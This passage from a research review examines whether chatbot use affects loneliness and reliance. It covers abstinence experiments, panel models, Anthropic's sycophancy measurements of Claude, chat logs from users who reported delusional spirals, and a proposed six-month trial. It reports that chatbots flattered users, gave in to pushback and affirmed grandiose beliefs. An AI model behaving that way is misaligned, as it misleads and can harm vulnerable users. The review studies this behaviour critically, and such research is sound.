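Zhao and colleagues used a model that allows for missing answers, and they got similar estimates when they gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left. These methods can correct for differences that the researchers had measured, but not for something that happened to people later. For example, someone whose social life becomes busier in June may stop answering surveys if little depends on it, but continue if $80 does. The control group would then lose people just as they became more sociable, while the treatment group kept them. This could create both the lower loneliness and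 the widening gap in social contact. Giving both groups the same large bonus for the final survey would have made this less likely.

### What participants knew and who took part

Participants also knew how long their own break was. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may look for signs that the break helped, and many people have heard that chatbots make users lonely. The lack of any effect on mood is evidence against a general tendency to report improvements, but not against a specific expectation of feeling less lonely.

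At the follow-up, people from the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (−0.43 SD). But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the researchers found no detectable difference in messages or time. The records are imprecise and leave out other assistants, so the self-reports could still be accurate. But if people overstated how much their habits had changed, they may also have overstated how much their loneliness had changed.

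The records also make the lasting drop in loneliness harder to explain. If AI use crowds out conversation, most of the benefit should disappear once people return to their old level of use. Perhaps participants kept up the contacts they had made.

Imperfect compliance probably made the estimated effect smaller. Of the treatment participants who finished, 81% kept to the full break, while 92% of the control group kept to its single day. The main results are intent-to-treat effects. If only people who fully complied benefited, the effect on them would be about −0.12 SD. But a single forbidden message counted as a violation, so many of those who didn't fully comply probably got most of the effect too.

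People who refused to give up AI for $40 a week are missing from the results. If some of them rely on it for company they can't easily find elsewhere, a break could leave them lonelier. Participants stopped while their friends and colleagues kept using AI. If a whole office stopped together, people might ask each other for help more often than participants did.

### Isolating sycophancy

During the break, participants lost the assistant's recipes, code, company and agreement all at once, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them mattered. Few of the conversations were personal, so flattery about quarrels is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in satisfaction. Sycophancy could still matter in practical tasks, since someone whose chatbot calls a draft excellent has less reason to show it to a colleague. In the three-week trial, social satisfaction was lower after sycophantic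 advice. That is compatible with the rise here, but the two results could have entirely different causes.

To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers could randomly assign existing chatbot users to keep their usual chatbot, use a version changed only to agree less, or use no AI at all. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the extra agreement, and the difference between the first and third would show the effect of AI use as a whole. Other teams in the project behind the 2020 Facebook experiment used a similar approach, keeping people on the platform and changing a single feature, such as how the feed ranked posts.

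The less agreeable chatbot would have to stay as warm, quick and useful as before, or people might react to a worse product rather than to the drop in agreeableness. The researchers could check its quality by scoring replies from both versions, and they wouldn't have to tell participants which version they were using. They should also record use of other assistants, since people who miss the approval may look for it elsewhere.

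Such an experiment would have to be large. If reducing agreement produced a third of the loneliness effect that Zhao and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 9,000 people across the first two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it with the same surveys. A smaller experiment could focus on outcomes more closely tied to sycophancy, such as how certain people are after a disagreement, whether they ask anyone else about it and whether they apologise.

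## Panel surveys and chat logs of people who choose their own use

Outside experiments, people choose how long they talk to a chatbot and what they tell it. Some randomized trials leave part of that choice to participants too. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave 981 people ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to the chatbot, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Participants had to use it every day but could choose how long each day.

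The assigned conditions had no significant effect on how people fared. But those who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also showed more signs of problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control or gets in the way of other things.

### A correlation inside a randomized trial

A randomized trial supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned at random. In this trial, they randomly assigned participants to type or speak, but participants chose how long they used ChatGPT. Someone whose partner had just moved out might have talked to ChatGPT for an hour every night, and would probably have ended the month lonelier with or without it. Adjusting for loneliness in the first survey wouldn't account for this if the partner left in the second week.

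The researchers could have tested the effect of time spent chatting by offering a randomly chosen half of the participants a bonus for longer conversations. If that half had talked more and become lonelier than the other half, the extra time would be the likely cause. Two experiments described earlier did vary use at random, one with French adults and one with ChatGPT users who took a break. In both, using AI more left people lonelier. The correlation that Fang and colleagues found may therefore be partly causal, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

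The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions is also limited evidence. As in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, no group went without a chatbot. If the researchers split people evenly among the three kinds of conversation, a simple comparison of two kinds had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, which is larger than many effects in this field.

Guingrich and Graziano ran into the same difficulty when they analyzed the Replika group of their three-week trial. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot, and people who saw more of these qualities reported a greater impact on their relationships. The trial assigned people to Replika at random, but it did not randomize how human the chatbot seemed to them. The impact measure also counted an answer's distance from neutral in either direction, so a "greater impact"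 could mean that Replika had helped.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Panel studies can show which changes tend to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four.

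In each survey, people said how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. They also said how emotionally isolated they had felt and answered a broader set of questions about social connection. Between 26% and 30% of people reported some social use in each survey.

| Measure | Link with chatbot use four months later | Link with chatbot use four months earlier |
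|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | More isolated people went on to use chatbots more | More use came before more isolation |
| Social connection (broader scale) | Less connected people went on to use chatbots more | No significant link |

Both measures suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only the emotional isolation measure suggests that chatbots also make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she would expect chatbot use to affect people's feelings of isolation before it affected a more stable view of themselves. That is plausible, but as with the trends in oracle requests, the links between chatbot use and the two measures may not really differ. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

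Dunn's earlier research found that people feel socially connected right after talking to a chatbot. A single-session experiment could therefore correctly record a benefit even if months of use made people lonelier.

If the links in both directions are causal, they form a feedback loop, but its effects need not keep growing. Suppose a 1 SD rise in chatbot use makes a person 0.1 SD more isolated four months later, and a 1 SD rise in isolation increases use by 0.1 SD over the same interval (both figures are invented). Someone whose use rose by 1 SD would be 0.1 SD more isolated after four months, and that isolation would add only 0.01 SD to their use after eight months. In the panel, the average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year, which fits a weak loop better than one whose effects keep growing.

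### Differences between people and changes within a person

Chatbot use and loneliness can be linked because lonely people use chatbots more, or because a person grows lonelier after a month of heavier use. The example of two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, shows why researchers can confuse these two explanations. The table gives each person's chatbot hours in each of two months, and their loneliness one month after each on a scale from 0 to 10, under three assumptions about how chatbot use affects loneliness.

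| Person and month | Chatbot hours | Loneliness if use has no effect | Loneliness if use makes people lonelier | Loneliness if use makes people less lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, March | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ana, April | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben, March | 14 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben, April | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Ben uses the chatbot more than Ana and is lonelier in every column. Ana averages 4 hours and a loneliness of 3 in each column, and Ben averages 12 hours and a loneliness of 7. A researcher who compared Ben with Ana would therefore find the same link between use and loneliness whether the chatbot was harmless, harmful or helpful. To tell which it was, the researcher has to compare each person's heavier month with their own lighter month.

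For decades, psychologists mostly used the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts a person's loneliness from their earlier loneliness and their earlier chatbot use. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains that its results mix differences between people with changes within a person. In 2015, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed a version that separates them, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It begins by splitting each answer into three parts:

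x(i,t) = μx(t) + Ix(i) + x′(i,t)

y(i,t) = μy(t) + Iy(i) + y′(i,t)

It then relates the last part of each answer to the same person's previous survey:

x′(i,t) = βx × x′(i,t−1) + γx × y′(i,t−1) + dx(i,t)

y′(i,t) = βy × y′(i,t−1) + γy × x′(i,t−1) + dy(i,t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(i,t), y(i,t) | Chatbot use and loneliness of person i in survey t |
| μx(t), μy(t) | The whole group's average use and loneliness in survey t |
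| Ix(i), Iy(i) | How far person i's usual use and loneliness are from the group's average |
| x′(i,t), y′(i,t) | How far person i is from their own usual level in survey t |
| βx, βy | How much of a departure from the usual level carries over to the next survey |
| γx | Expected change in use after a person was one point lonelier than usual |
| γy | Expected change in loneliness after a person used a chatbot one hour more than usual |
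| dx(i,t), dy(i,t) | Whatever the equations leave unexplained |

The β and γ values can differ from one pair of surveys to the next. Ben's 14 hours in March are the group's average of 8, plus 4 because he usually uses the chatbot more than average and 2 because March was a heavy month for him. If nothing carries over from one month to the next, γy is 0 in the table's first loneliness column, 0.5 in the second and −0.5 in the third. With real data, researchers need many people and at least three surveys to estimate these values.

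The model's main advantage is that it adjusts for all stable differences between people, measured or not, as long as the influence of those differences stays constant, as *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains. If Ben is lonelier than Ana because he has always been shy, his shyness is part of Iy, so it can't distort γy.

### What the model cannot rule out

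The adjustment doesn't cover anything that changes during the study. Suppose Ben loses his job in March. He has more time to talk to a chatbot that month, and by April he misses his colleagues. His chatbot use rises above its usual level before his loneliness does, so in the model his loneliness would look like an effect of the chatbot, although losing the job caused both. For this reason, Usami warns that a link within a person isn't necessarily causal.

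Folk and Dunn asked about several major events, including moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people tended to feel less socially connected four months after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and feeling less connected. But an event might raise chatbot use for only a few weeks, which a survey four months later could miss. Other troubles, such as depression, develop gradually and may not be on any list of events.

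The time between surveys also affects the results. If an effect on loneliness faded as quickly as the effect in the social-media persuasion test, only about 5% of it would remain after four months. A link across that gap would then be more likely to come from people continuing to use chatbots than from the lasting effect of one month of heavy use. A panel surveyed every four months could therefore find no effect without contradicting a daily panel that found a strong one.

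Statisticians also disagree about the model. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes concerns that the stable part can be partly an artefact when the model's assumptions are wrong, and that results can be unreliable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. Folk and Dunn's four surveys meet the suggested minimum, but a third of their participants answered only one or two.

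### Character.AI users a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Two surveys are too few for the random-intercept model, so the researchers adjusted for people's well-being in the first survey.

The surveys measured how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives, how much people used them for companionship and how much people confided in them. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. A person whose use was 1 SD more intense than average in the first survey was about 0.43 SD above average a year later, and also used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more.

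Intensity of use in the first survey had no detectable direct link with well-being in the second (−0.03, p = 0.509), although the paper's title says that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being. Heavier use was associated with lower well-being in the second survey, but both were measured at the same time. People who became unhappy in the eleventh month and then turned to Character.AI for comfort would produce the same association.

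Zhang and colleagues also argue that chatbots displace human contact, and that this mainly explains the lower well-being associated with more intense use. In the second survey, people whose use was 1 SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these gives an indirect link of about 0.02 SD. The remaining direct link was larger, at 0.06 SD, but not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Taken at face value, the estimates attribute less than a third of the association to reduced contact.

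The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. Heavy users might have had little company before they tried a chatbot. Some uses could also increase human contact, which researchers would miss if they counted every hour with a chatbot as time away from people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned people to use an AI either to prepare for a difficult conversation or for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

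Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because nearly 60% had left Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 still on Prolific, about nine in ten answered again. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically by estimating each person's chance of returning, but the correction can't show what happened to those who didn't. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the results were similar with and without them.

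### How often a real chatbot flatters its users

None of these surveys recorded what the chatbots wrote, but a company can measure this from its own records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, not counting requests for general information.

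An automatic classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of guidance conversations, so they contributed about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

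These figures quantify part of the exposure rate. The three-week trial had twelve sessions, and at the rate Anthropic found, about three of twelve conversations with Claude about relationships would be sycophantic. Among all the conversations in the filtered sample, only about half a percent were both requests for personal guidance and sycophantic. The researchers did not count sycophancy about essays, code and business plans here.

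An average like this can hide large differences between people. Because the researchers filtered for unique users, the sample shows how common sycophancy is across users but not how often the same person encounters it. Someone who asks about a failing marriage every night for two months might have 15 sycophantic conversations, while someone who asks only for recipes would have none about personal guidance. Exposure may therefore be highest for people going through a bad time.

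Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations in which people pushed back and 9% of those in which they did not. Anthropic attributes the difference to user pressure. Part of it may come from the scoring, because a chatbot can fail to hold its position only if someone challenges it.

The company was also grading its own product with another of its models, which could miss some of the same problems. The researchers checked a few of the classifier's judgments by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. The rate can also change between models. In a test built from conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

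### Chat logs from people who reported harm

A random sample of conversations will contain few of the most serious cases, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) sought them out for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. They found participants through a survey, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project, and excluded logs without signs of delusional thinking. Some participants believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious, and one participant died by suicide.

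The team read through the logs and drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots wrote. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure. Agreement was far lower for some labels, so figures for individual labels need caution.

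Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70% did. They weighted every participant equally for the lower figure, which may explain the difference. Both figures are many times higher than the rate for Claude, but the Claude analysis counted different things.

| | Claude guidance conversations | Logs from people reporting harm |
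|---|---|---|
| Who the users were | Claude users who asked for personal guidance | 19 people selected for harm and delusional thinking |
| What the researchers counted | Conversations | Individual chatbot messages |
| What counted as sycophancy | Failing to disagree, giving in, overpraising or lacking frankness | Any of six behaviours, including summarising the user's words to show understanding |
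| Sycophancy rate | 9% | More than 70% |

The difference in units can't explain the gap, because a single message may be enough for a whole conversation to count as sycophantic. The definitions probably explain some of it. In about 36% of its messages in the logs, the chatbot gave a summary that signalled understanding, which a good listener might also do. But in 37.5% of messages it told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which is much harder to defend.

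The logs have no comparison group, so they can't show that this flattery caused the delusions. To test that, researchers would need logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o also flattered the unharmed users in 70% of its messages, the amount of flattery wouldn't explain why some users developed delusions and others did not.

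After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to write them.

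### What logs and surveys each leave out

Suppose a man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner asks a chatbot about it and ends the conversation by thanking it. A researcher with the log can see that the chatbot told him he was right, but not how sure he was beforehand, whether he believed the reply, or whether he rang his sister the next day. If he writes more confidently about the quarrel a month later, it may be because a friend took his side in the meantime. If he stops writing about it, he may have made peace with his sister or stopped speaking to her.

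About 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

Researchers could survey the man about how certain he is and whether he has apologised, but they would learn little about what the chatbot told him. He and his neighbour might both report using a chatbot for advice every day, even though his agrees with everything he says and hers often disagrees. If the researchers treated both as equally exposed, they might find no average effect of chatbot use even if sycophancy had a strong effect. Asking people how sycophantic their chatbot is wouldn't solve this, since Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to regard sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

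People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can also fail to reflect what they discuss with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study from the Stanford laboratory involved in the Character.AI panel, which combined surveys with transcripts. According to PhillyVoice, just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for talking to chatbots, but more than 80% of the transcripts the team reviewed centred on emotional and social support. People who came mainly for entertainment may also have confided in a character. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, but the study did not follow them over time, so the lower well-being may have come before the intense use.

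## How to measure attitude change and reliance over months

None of the studies described so far randomly varied sycophancy in people's ordinary chatbot use and then followed those people for months. The trial proposed here would do both, but nobody has carried it out. Its unsourced numbers are judgements about what is practical.

### A six-month trial

Researchers would recruit 7,000 people who already use a chatbot every week and give them an assistant that the research team runs. Everyone would use the default version for a month. Then half of them, chosen at random, would switch to a version that agrees with them less, while the rest kept the default. After six months, those who had switched would return to the default, and the researchers would survey everyone again one and three months later.

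| Part of the trial | Gap it fills |
|---|---|
| Existing users who choose their own topics | When researchers assign the topic, they also decide how often sycophancy can occur |
| A month with the unmodified assistant | Gives several earlier measurements of each outcome and lets some of the novelty wear off |
| Random assignment to default or reduced sycophancy | Panels can't separate a chatbot's influence from people's reasons for using it |
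| Chat logs, shared with consent | Surveys don't show what the chatbot wrote |
| One-week diaries in months 1, 3 and 6 | Monthly surveys miss the order of events within a week |
| Monthly surveys | A first and a last survey can't tell a lasting difference from a growing or fading one |
| Follow-up after everyone returns to the default | Trials that stop measuring on the last day of use can't estimate retention |

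The study would pay participants for surveys but not for conversations, since paying for conversations would hide how much people want to use the assistant. The assistant therefore has to be good enough that people keep using it without pay. The average rating of the assistant that Velez and colleagues built rose slightly during the first month, from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42. These shifts are a reason to wait a month before comparing versions.

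Recruitment would be harder. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million people to recruit 3,160 participants, and at that rate recruiting 7,000 would take about 11 million emails. A company with a popular chatbot could run the trial on its own product, provided independent researchers held the data and registered the analysis in advance.

The less sycophantic version could use the default instructions plus one to mention the best reason for doubting the user's view whenever there is a good one. Velez and colleagues tested their persuasive instructions by replaying people's real opening messages through the model. The chatbot brought up basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it, but the gap was wider in live use. Researchers should therefore keep comparing the two versions after the trial begins. A small pilot can also reveal side effects.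 Akbulut and colleagues ran one for two days with 119 people, noticed the model making conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main study.

The first follow-up has to come before any effect has faded. If the effect shrank to 60% of its size every three weeks, as the social-media persuasion test suggested, about 48% would remain after one month and 11% after three. The second follow-up would help show whether a small part never fades.

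A virtual coin toss could assign each of another 600 people to one of the two versions every morning. The researchers would then compare each person's days on one version with their days on the other. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly randomised repeatedly within each person. Every participant made three decisions in each of the three conditions and a tenth in a condition chosen at random. If three diary weeks gave 21 days per person, and people had a personal conversation on one day in five, the researchers would have 2,520 useful days. That is enough to detect an immediate effect of 0.11 SD, where the SD measures the day-to-day variation in one person's answers.

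Switching participants between two chatbot versions daily can't measure a cumulative effect, because the influence of one version may carry over into days with the other. But it would estimate the effect of a single exposure under the same kind of use as in the main trial, which estimates the total effect. The accumulation model needs both estimates.

### Attitudes on topics raised and never raised

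A sycophantic chatbot agrees with both supporters and opponents, so the average opinion may not change even as both sides become more extreme. Suppose four people rate a proposal +1, +1, −1 and −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and six months later rate it +2, +2, −2 and −2. The average is 0 both times, but everyone is twice as far from the midpoint. A study therefore needs at least four measures of each attitude.

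| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Position | Agreement with a statement, from −3 to +3 |
| Extremity | Distance of that answer from 0 |
| Certainty | How sure the person is, from 0 to 100 |
| Openness to correction | How far the answer moves after a good argument or fact against it |

Conlon and Schwardmann measured two kinds of certainty. After deciding how much money to send to a stranger, participants said how certain they were that the best amount lay within 10 cents of their choice, and how certain they were that it lay on their side of $1.50. People can be sure which side is right but unsure of the exact answer. Sycophancy is more likely to affect certainty about the side, since it mostly consists of telling people that they are on the right one.

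Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants to guess what share of other people had chosen the same side as them, and paid for accurate guesses. This question would be useful in a long-running study because researchers can check the answers. Someone whose chatbot always sides with them may come to overestimate how many people would do the same.

To measure open-mindedness, researchers could show people one person's account of a quarrel, ask who was in the right, and then show them the other person's account and ask again. Someone open to correction should revise their judgment when the second account contains something important. This would be better than asking people whether they are open-minded, which is unlikely to reveal much. The researchers would need a new pair of accounts for each survey, and should check beforehand that the pairs are about equally persuasive.

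The surveys should cover subjects that each person has discussed with the chatbot and subjects they haven't. Software could read each person's conversations from the first month and choose ten statements from a bank of a hundred, five on subjects the person had raised and five on subjects they had not. It has to choose them before the random assignment, because a less agreeable chatbot might change what people talk about, and lists drawn up later would not be comparable between the groups.

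If the default chatbot also makes people surer about subjects that never came up, flattery on unrelated subjects probably does add up.

A bank of statements won't cover personal matters like the birthday dinner. For these, the assistant could ask users how sure they are that they're right before it gives its first reply, and researchers could ask again a day later. Because the question itself might make people reconsider, it should appear in only a small random share of conversations.

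### Five kinds of reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which happens on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the chatbot replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A solicitor who checks every citation a chatbot supplies may still lose the ability to find them unaided. A single "reliance" score would combine the two, so the trial would measure five things separately.

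| Kind of reliance | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Conversations and minutes in the logs | Whether the use is sensible |
| Acting on advice | A question two weeks later about a specific piece of advice | Whether the person would have done it anyway |
| Accepting wrong advice | Test tasks with planted errors | How often real advice is wrong |
| Asking other people less | Diary questions about whom the person consulted | Whether those people would have advised better |
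| Performance without the chatbot | Timed tasks with no AI | How often the person will have to manage alone |

These measures may well move in different directions. Someone with the less sycophantic assistant might use it less often but trust it more when they do, because it sometimes disagrees.

The researchers should wait before asking whether people acted on advice, since few people can leave a job or repair a friendship the same day. To estimate what people would have done anyway, they could also ask about a sensible step that the chatbot didn't suggest. Random assignment also accounts for this in comparisons between the two groups, as long as both versions give the same kind of advice.

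To test reliance on wrong advice, the trial needs errors that are harder to spot than those in the paperclip task. Participants might check a phone bill or plan a journey with help from an assistant that makes one believable mistake. The researchers would plant errors only in these tasks and correct them at the end of the session. They should also record whether participants check the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the answers are right.

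Participants could do tasks without AI, such as writing to an upset relative and finding the weak point in an argument. Judges who didn't know which version of the assistant each person had used would score the results. A browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used could block AI services for half an hour while people worked, though they could still cheat with a phone. Because both groups keep an assistant, this comparison would show only whether sycophancy affects skill, for instance by discouraging people from revising a first draft.

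### Weight of advice

For questions with a numerical answer, psychologists have a standard measure of how far people follow advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman thinks a new boiler will cost £2,000. A chatbot suggests £3,000, and she settles on £2,600. The weight of advice is (2,600 − 2,000) ÷ (3,000 − 2,000), or 0.6, so she moved 60% of the way to the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

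*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covers 129 datasets with 17,296 people. It found an average weight of 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for those suggesting high quality. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.38 for forecasts from an enterprise AI. When two independent estimates are equally good, it is sensible to average them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, people usually give advice too little weight.

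Whether a high weight is overreliance depends on how accurate the advice is. If the boiler really costs £2,200, the advice doubled the woman's error from £200 to £400, but if it costs £3,000, she should have moved further. The trial should therefore mix correct and incorrect advice and compare the weights. Someone who gives both a weight of 0.6 can't tell them apart, while someone who gives correct advice 0.6 and incorrect advice 0.1 is relying on the assistant well.

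Sycophancy is a further difficulty because the advice may depend on what the user has already written. If the woman mentions her £2,000 guess, the chatbot might lower its estimate to £2,200. If she then settles on £2,150, her weight of advice is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, although she has moved by only £150 instead of £600. She would appear to rely more on a chatbot that had influenced her less. The researchers should therefore fix the advice in the test tasks before anyone gives an estimate.

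The formula also fails when the initial estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). When the two are close, a tiny revision can produce a huge weight. People also sometimes revise past the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts this at about 6% of cases in the literature and follows the common practice of setting the weight to 1 in those cases. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing questions on which few people will guess near the advice.

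The average weight can also hide differences between participants. If half ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had given the advice and their own judgment equal weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses this risk. Plotting the individual weights usually reveals such a split.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues explain why such measures work poorly for conversation. A chatbot may give arguments for both sides, make no clear recommendation, or influence how someone thinks about a problem long before they reach a decision. There is no formula for how much weight the man gave to the advice about his sister. For writing tasks, the researchers suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version. For personal advice, the delayed question about what people did is probably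 the best available substitute.

### Scoring sycophancy in each conversation

The logs would contain more conversations than people could read, so a language model would have to score them. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 10,019 conversations. They listed 201 considerations relevant to their 30 decisions, and a model marked which of them the chatbot had mentioned. Their main measure of sycophancy was the share of mentioned considerations that favoured the user's leaning. The model also rated agreement and flattery from 1 to 9. Its ratings correlated strongly with research assistants' ratings of a random subset.

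Ordinary conversations have no ready-made list of considerations, and a chatbot that supports the user may simply be right. To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, the researchers could take a random sample of opening messages and rewrite each one so that the user leans the other way. In one version the man skipped the dinner and hopes to hear that he was right, and in the other he went and hopes for the same. Then

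sycophancy score = share of arguments for skipping when he skipped − share of arguments for skipping when he went

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the score is 0.5. A chatbot that gave the same arguments in both cases would score 0, whichever side it favoured. Only the team's copy of the chatbot would see the rewritten message.

The automatic scores then need a reliability check. Two people would read 500 conversations independently, without knowing which version of the assistant had produced them, and settle their disagreements. The researchers would compare the result with the model's labels. Simple agreement is a poor guide when sycophancy is uncommon, as this invented result shows:

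| | Model: sycophantic | Model: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| People: sycophantic | 30 | 20 |
| People: not sycophantic | 20 | 430 |

The model agrees with the readers in 460 of 500 cases, or 92%, yet it misses two-fifths of the sycophantic conversations. Labelling every conversation "not sycophantic" would have achieved 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

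Both the readers and the model call 10% of conversations sycophantic, so they would agree by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% of cases. They actually agree in 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, which is too low to treat any single label as reliable. The two readers' agreement with each other indicates how high the model could be expected to score. The team should repeat the check for each version and every few months, because a scorer that detects blunt flattery may miss subtler flattery.

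Users' ratings can serve as a second check. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32), though those chatbots differed much more than the two versions in this trial would. The scale also measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. People were less inclined to use a chatbot they found obsequious and more inclined to use one they found excited, but the overall sycophancy score had almost no relation to intention to use.

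### How many participants the trial needs

By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive, counting errors in both directions. An estimate is then significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold four times in five, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With n people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ n) SD. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

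people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d²

In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot narrowed people's preference for advice from friends and family by 0.19 SD. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 434 people per group (15.68 ÷ 0.19²). With 20% dropout, researchers would have to recruit about 543 per group.

This is the minimum for a favourable case. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the 0.19 by dividing by the standard deviation of participants' three-week averages, which vary less than single answers. If one week's answers correlate at 0.7 with another's, the same difference would be 0.17 SD in a single survey, and detecting it would take about 540 people per group. The default and reduced versions would also differ less than the two chatbots in that trial. Halving the effect from 0.19 to 0.095 would quadruple the required sample to about 1,740 per group.

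A more demanding target is the 0.034 SD by which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion. Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 0.018 with 2,566 people. To detect 0.034 SD, the standard error has to fall to 0.034 ÷ 2.8, or 0.01214. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so

people who must finish = 2,566 × (0.018 ÷ 0.01214)² ≈ 5,600

The total for both groups is 5,600. With 20% dropout, the researchers would need to recruit 5,600 ÷ 0.8, or 7,000 people, the size of the proposed trial. About 19% dropped out over eight weeks, so dropout could easily be higher over six months. If it reached 35%, the trial would need about 8,600 recruits. Unequal dropout between the groups would be a worse problem, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it, so both groups should receive the same payments on the same dates.

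The calculation also assumes that the new outcomes are as predictable as opinions on basic income. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each person's opinion, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the final answers. Without those measurements, detecting 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people in each group. Researchers could match that precision for the ten chosen statements only if they measured responses to them several times in the first month. They couldn't take earlier measurements for a quarrel that hadn't happened yet, and for such outcomes 2,800 people per group could detect a difference of about 0.075 SD.

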